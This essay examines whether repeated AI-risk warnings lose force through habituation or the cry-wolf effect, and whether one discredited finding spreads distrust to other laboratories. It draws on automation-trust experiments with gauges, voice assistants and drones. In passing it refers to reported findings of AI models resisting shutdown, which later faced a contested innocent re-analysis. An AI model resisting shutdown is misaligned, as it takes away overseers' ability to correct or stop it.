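Habituation does the most harm when an important warning looks like earlier ones that weren't important. Researchers who want readers to notice a real incident should say in the headline what is different about it, such as that it happened outside a test. Making every finding sound equally shocking would make real incidents harder to notice.

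### What story counts and opinion polls can't show

If polls show public concern about AI danger falling while news stories about it multiply, that is weak evidence of habituation, because story counts measure what journalists published rather than what any one person read. Similarly, American authorities sent 7,098 emergency alerts to phones in 2018, according to Lambropoulos and colleagues, but nobody's phone received more than a small fraction of them.

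Even accurate counts of what people read would not show whether habituation had weakened the effect of warnings. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI danger in one year and 200 in the next, and public concern rises by 10 percentage points in both years. Habituation would explain this if each story had half as much effect in the second year. But the extra stories may instead have mostly reached people who had already read the others, or covered less serious events. Some people may also have become less concerned after using AI without trouble, which would offset the effect of the extra stories.

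Rising concern doesn't rule out habituation, because concern might have risen further if people had paid full attention. There may also have been more stories because the systems became more dangerous, in which case concern should rise whether or not people pay less attention. Falling concern could mean that people had learned of false alarms, trusted new safety measures, or begun to worry more about another subject.

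Polls also measure attention poorly. Asking about AI danger brings it to the respondent's mind, so a person who scrolls past every story about AI may still say she is very concerned. The Californians Turner studied came to feel less urgency about the earthquake without becoming more sceptical of it, so a poll that asked only whether they believed the forecasters would have missed the change.

An experiment could distinguish habituation from the cry-wolf effect by randomly assigning people to read either two or twenty reports of misalignment findings over several weeks. Half of each group would later learn that some of the findings were wrong. Everyone would then see one new report, and the experimenters would record how long people read it, how likely they thought the danger was, and whether a different format or a month's break changed their responses. If people who had read twenty reports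 spent less time on the new one but thought the danger just as likely, and a break restored their attention, that would be habituation. If they kept reading but believed the warnings less, and only after learning that earlier findings were wrong, that would be the cry-wolf effect.

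## Whether one discredited warning lowers trust in other sources

Most alarm experiments have a single alarm, so participants know which source to blame when it is wrong. Readers of AI safety research have to decide which sources to trust less. When researchers at Google DeepMind offered an innocent explanation for the shutdown results, readers could have lost trust in the original paper, in the group that wrote it, or in everyone who publishes warnings about AI. Losing trust in all of them would have been odd, because DeepMind's team also works on AI safety, so readers would have lost trust in the people who made the correction too.

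A reader's trust depends heavily on whether she judges laboratories separately or as one source. Suppose she expects 80% of warnings from each of five laboratories to be true, and she learns at a rate of 0.2 under the error-correction rule. Critics then discredit one finding from each laboratory. If she judges the laboratories separately, her trust in each falls to 64%. If she treats all five as one source, she counts every mistake against all of them, and her trust falls to 26%.

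### Panels with several gauges

Psychologists have studied this question by giving people several automated aids at once and making one of them unreliable. Trust is component-specific if people lose trust only in the faulty aid, and system-wide if they also lose trust in the others. In these experiments, an aid's reliability is the share of all its judgements that are correct, including the times it correctly stays silent, so it differs from PPV.

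In Keller and Rice (2009), *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight while keeping a moving target lined up. Each gauge had an aid that checked for faults, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to form one impression of both aids' reliability instead of judging each separately.

A journal article by the same pair used aids that were 75%, 85% or 100% reliable, and participants chose whether to agree with them. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one. They also point out a weakness of the design. There were only two aids, so the faulty one made up half of the system.

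Later experiments used more aids. In one with four gauges, people still grouped the aids together, even when the faulty one made only misses. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes another experiment with four gauges, in which the aids were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' performance, but they still largely treated the aids as one system.

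Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, and Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) describe the same design in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was 70% reliable and made either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error reduced people's dependence on the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more. This was true of both compliance and reliance (leaving things alone when an aid raises no alarm).

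If people simply averaged the aids, one bad aid should matter less as the number of good ones grows. With one aid at 70% and the rest at 100%, the average is 85% for two aids, 92.5% for four and about 96% for eight. A reader who averaged this way would barely react to one discredited finding if she knew of a hundred others. But most readers know of only a few, and someone who had read about four would lose a quarter of her evidence if one were discredited.

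A faulty automated aid can also lower people's trust in reliable ones, though usually by less than it lowers trust in itself. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review research on this "pull down" effect. They cite an experiment in which people who based their trust on the system as a whole performed worse with every aid, however reliable it was.

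### When people keep the aids apart

People sometimes judge aids separately. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Participants lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the others. These experiments lasted several days, whereas most later experiments gave people less than an hour with the system. Lopez and colleagues suggest that experience might help people tell the parts apart, but nobody had tested this directly.

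Their own experiment varied how separate the parts seemed. Eighty-two students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. All the lights worked for the first 12 rounds. In the next 48 rounds, the living room assistant failed 40% of the time and told the student each time. The students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100.

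| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, students' trust in the living room assistant fell, but the small drop for the other rooms was not statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose after the fault, the opposite of the effect in the gauge experiments. The lights in those rooms may have seemed better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that students were still learning how good the working lights were. Trust had been below 50 even when nothing had gone wrong.

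The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation, so the trust they reported did not clearly affect what they did. The task was easy and mistakes had no consequences, whereas people in the gauge experiments often had time pressure or a second task. Lopez and colleagues think this difference may be why some students judged each room separately. If they are right, a busy policymaker is more likely than an AI researcher to judge the whole field by one bad paper.

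Making machines look different does not always stop distrust from spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment with four drones in which distrust spread as it had in earlier studies, even when the drones had different colours, sizes and wing shapes. Participants probably noticed the differences but still thought of all four as drones. Similarly, someone who knows that Anthropic and Apollo Research are different organisations might still think of both as "AI doomers".

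Expertise may help keep distrust of one source from spreading to others. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each monitored four simulated drones, and in four of their six flights one drone was unreliable. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and apparent abilities made no clear difference. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and Lyons says it needs repeating.

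Whether distrust spreads may also depend on the type of task. Atchley (2023), in *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, had people supervise three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When one became less reliable, people lost trust only in that one. But Atchley acknowledges that coding problems with another of the tasks compromised the findings.

### One described failure is enough

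Participants in the gauge experiments worked with faulty aids for many trials, but readers of AI research usually hear about a mistake only once. In a test closer to the readers' situation, Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. A control group imagined the same flight without the failure. Both groups then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen, from −3 to +3.

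In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel warning light came on when the tank was almost full, a false alarm in the strict sense. They rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the brakes.

In both studies, Rice and colleagues found that trust fell for the failed device and for the others, although participants had no information about how well the others worked. A previous study with European participants had found the same for the oxygen masks. Whether participants read about a failure accounted for 37% of the variation in their average trust in the flight study and 33% in the car study.

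These are large effects, but they overstate how much distrust spread to the other devices because the average includes the one that failed. If trust in the masks alone fell by four points, the average of the five ratings would fall by 0.8 even if the other four ratings, including the autopilot's, stayed the same. The studies show that distrust can spread after one described failure, but these percentages don't show how much of the loss came from that spread.

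Participants who felt more negatively about automation failures lost more trust. No other characteristic, including age, income, education and experience, predicted the loss. But participants reported their feelings after reading the scenario and rating the devices, so the imagined failure could have caused those feelings. People who already dislike AI companies might likewise react more strongly to a discredited finding, though this experiment can't show this.

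Distrust can therefore spread without repeated outcome feedback, but people must hear that one source was wrong and believe it. A reader who saw headlines about AI models resisting shutdown has no failure to hold against anyone if they never heard about DeepMind's re-analysis, or heard about it but thought the critics were mistaken. In the flight scenario the pilot's announcement settled the matter, whereas researchers still argue about what the shutdown results mean.

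Feedback may do more to contain distrust than to spread it. In a study that Lopez and colleagues review, participants who received feedback on every component trusted the good ones more than the bad one, but the bad one still lowered their trust in the good ones. After one laboratory's finding is discredited, readers of AI research may doubt other laboratories and never see an outcome that shows those laboratories were right. In Atchley's experiment, attempts to repair trust after the failures did not work.

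### From machines to research

It can be sensible for one failure to lower trust in other parts of a system when the parts are connected. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect its landing gear too. Lopez and colleagues point out that if a factory needs every subsystem to work for safe operation, it may want operators to stop using all of them when one fails. AI safety studies also share test scenarios, scoring methods and sometimes authors. If a language model used as a judge scores answers badly, every finding that relied on it becomes less certain.

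Suppose a reader thinks that a test method used by several laboratories is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, 80% of the findings based on it will hold up, and if it is unsound, 40% will. She therefore gives each finding a 60% chance of holding up. If critics discredit one finding, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the method is unsound from 50% to 75%. Her estimate for another laboratory's finding based on the same method should fall from 60% to 50%. If that laboratory used an unrelated method, her estimate should not change.

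When a finding fails, the reason matters as much as the failure in judging whether to trust other studies. A mistake in one team's spreadsheet is little reason to doubt other teams' work, while a contrived scenario that many teams copied is a strong reason to doubt theirs. Readers who hear only that "an AI study was wrong" can't tell which of these happened.

People may also judge researchers differently from gauges. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people search a simulated office building with two helpers, which they believed were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. Participants could tell good helpers from bad ones, but each helper's reliability still biased their opinion of the other. The size and direction of the bias depended on what they believed the helpers were. After an obvious mistake, participants were less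 likely to agree with a human helper than with a robot that had made the same mistake. This last finding concerns trust in the helper that erred, but it is a reason not to assume that results from gauges apply unchanged to scientists.

### Does the field have a budget of alarming claims?

Some people on AI safety forums argue that if the field makes too many alarming claims, the public will stop believing it. They conclude that researchers should make such claims only when the evidence is strong, and should set a higher bar for the demonstrations of risk they share with outsiders. The argument assumes that everyone in the field shares one reputation, so that a careless paper from one group lowers trust in the others.

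The gauge experiments give some support to the idea that one discredited warning lowers trust in other sources. Distrust of one faulty aid spread to the other seven even when those were perfect, and false alarms spread distrust more than misses did. Readers also tend to treat the field as a single group, as people did when they asked whether "AI safety people" had cried wolf about an earlier model.

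If organisations share a reputation, they can also overuse it, as fishermen can overfish a common lake. Suppose ten organisations share a reputation equally, and one of them publishes a dramatic but weak result. That organisation gets all the attention but bears only a tenth of the loss of trust when the result is discredited. Each organisation would then publish more weak results than is good for the group, which is an argument for some common standard.

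Alarming claims that prove true restore trust, however, so it is misleading to describe trust as a "budget" that every alarming claim uses up. In the example of the shared method, one discredited finding lowers the reader's estimate for the next from 60% to 50%, but two later findings that hold up would raise it to 63%. Each additional discredited finding also lowers trust by less. A second one would lower the estimate from 50% to 44%, and a third from 44% to 41%, because by then the reader already thinks the method is probably unsound.

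A budget for mistakes makes sense for a particular person making a particular decision. An official who funds follow-up work only when a finding has at least a 45% chance of holding up would stop after the second discredited finding, so the field's budget would be one mistake. An official who needs only a 35% chance would never stop in this example, because the estimate can't fall below 40%.

Withholding findings can also damage a reputation. In the eight-gauge experiment, misses spread distrust too, though less than false alarms did. If AI safety researchers kept quiet about weak evidence of a danger that later proved real, readers could reasonably ask what else they had withheld. Caviola and colleagues found that fear of blame already makes people reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters, and telling them that each warning lowers trust in the whole field would make them more reluctant.

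A good test would be to tell people that critics had discredited one laboratory's finding, then measure their trust in other sources. The possible explanations predict different results.

| Trust in | If the field shares one reputation | If readers blame a shared method | If each laboratory has its own reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory that used the same method | Falls | Falls | No change |
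| Another laboratory that used a different method | Falls | No change | No change |

Researchers should also ask participants how much they trust a science unrelated to AI. If that trust fell as well, participants would have become more suspicious of scientists in general, or just more cautious in answering questions about trust.

An experiment testing whether false alarms from one source lower trust in another would have to be large. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' study, extra false alarms from a single source had an effect of only 0.2 standard deviations. If the effect on a different source were half as large, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Keller and Rice had 36 participants in total, although each made many judgements, which makes small effects easier to detect.

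To test the budget claim, the researchers would also vary how many alarming findings people read about and how many of those findings had been discredited by critics. If trust fell as the number of findings rose, even when none had been discredited, that would support publishing fewer, though the researchers would need to rule out the possibility that people had just grown tired of the subject. If trust fell only as the number of discredited findings rose, laboratories would do better to check their results more carefully before announcing them, however many they announced.
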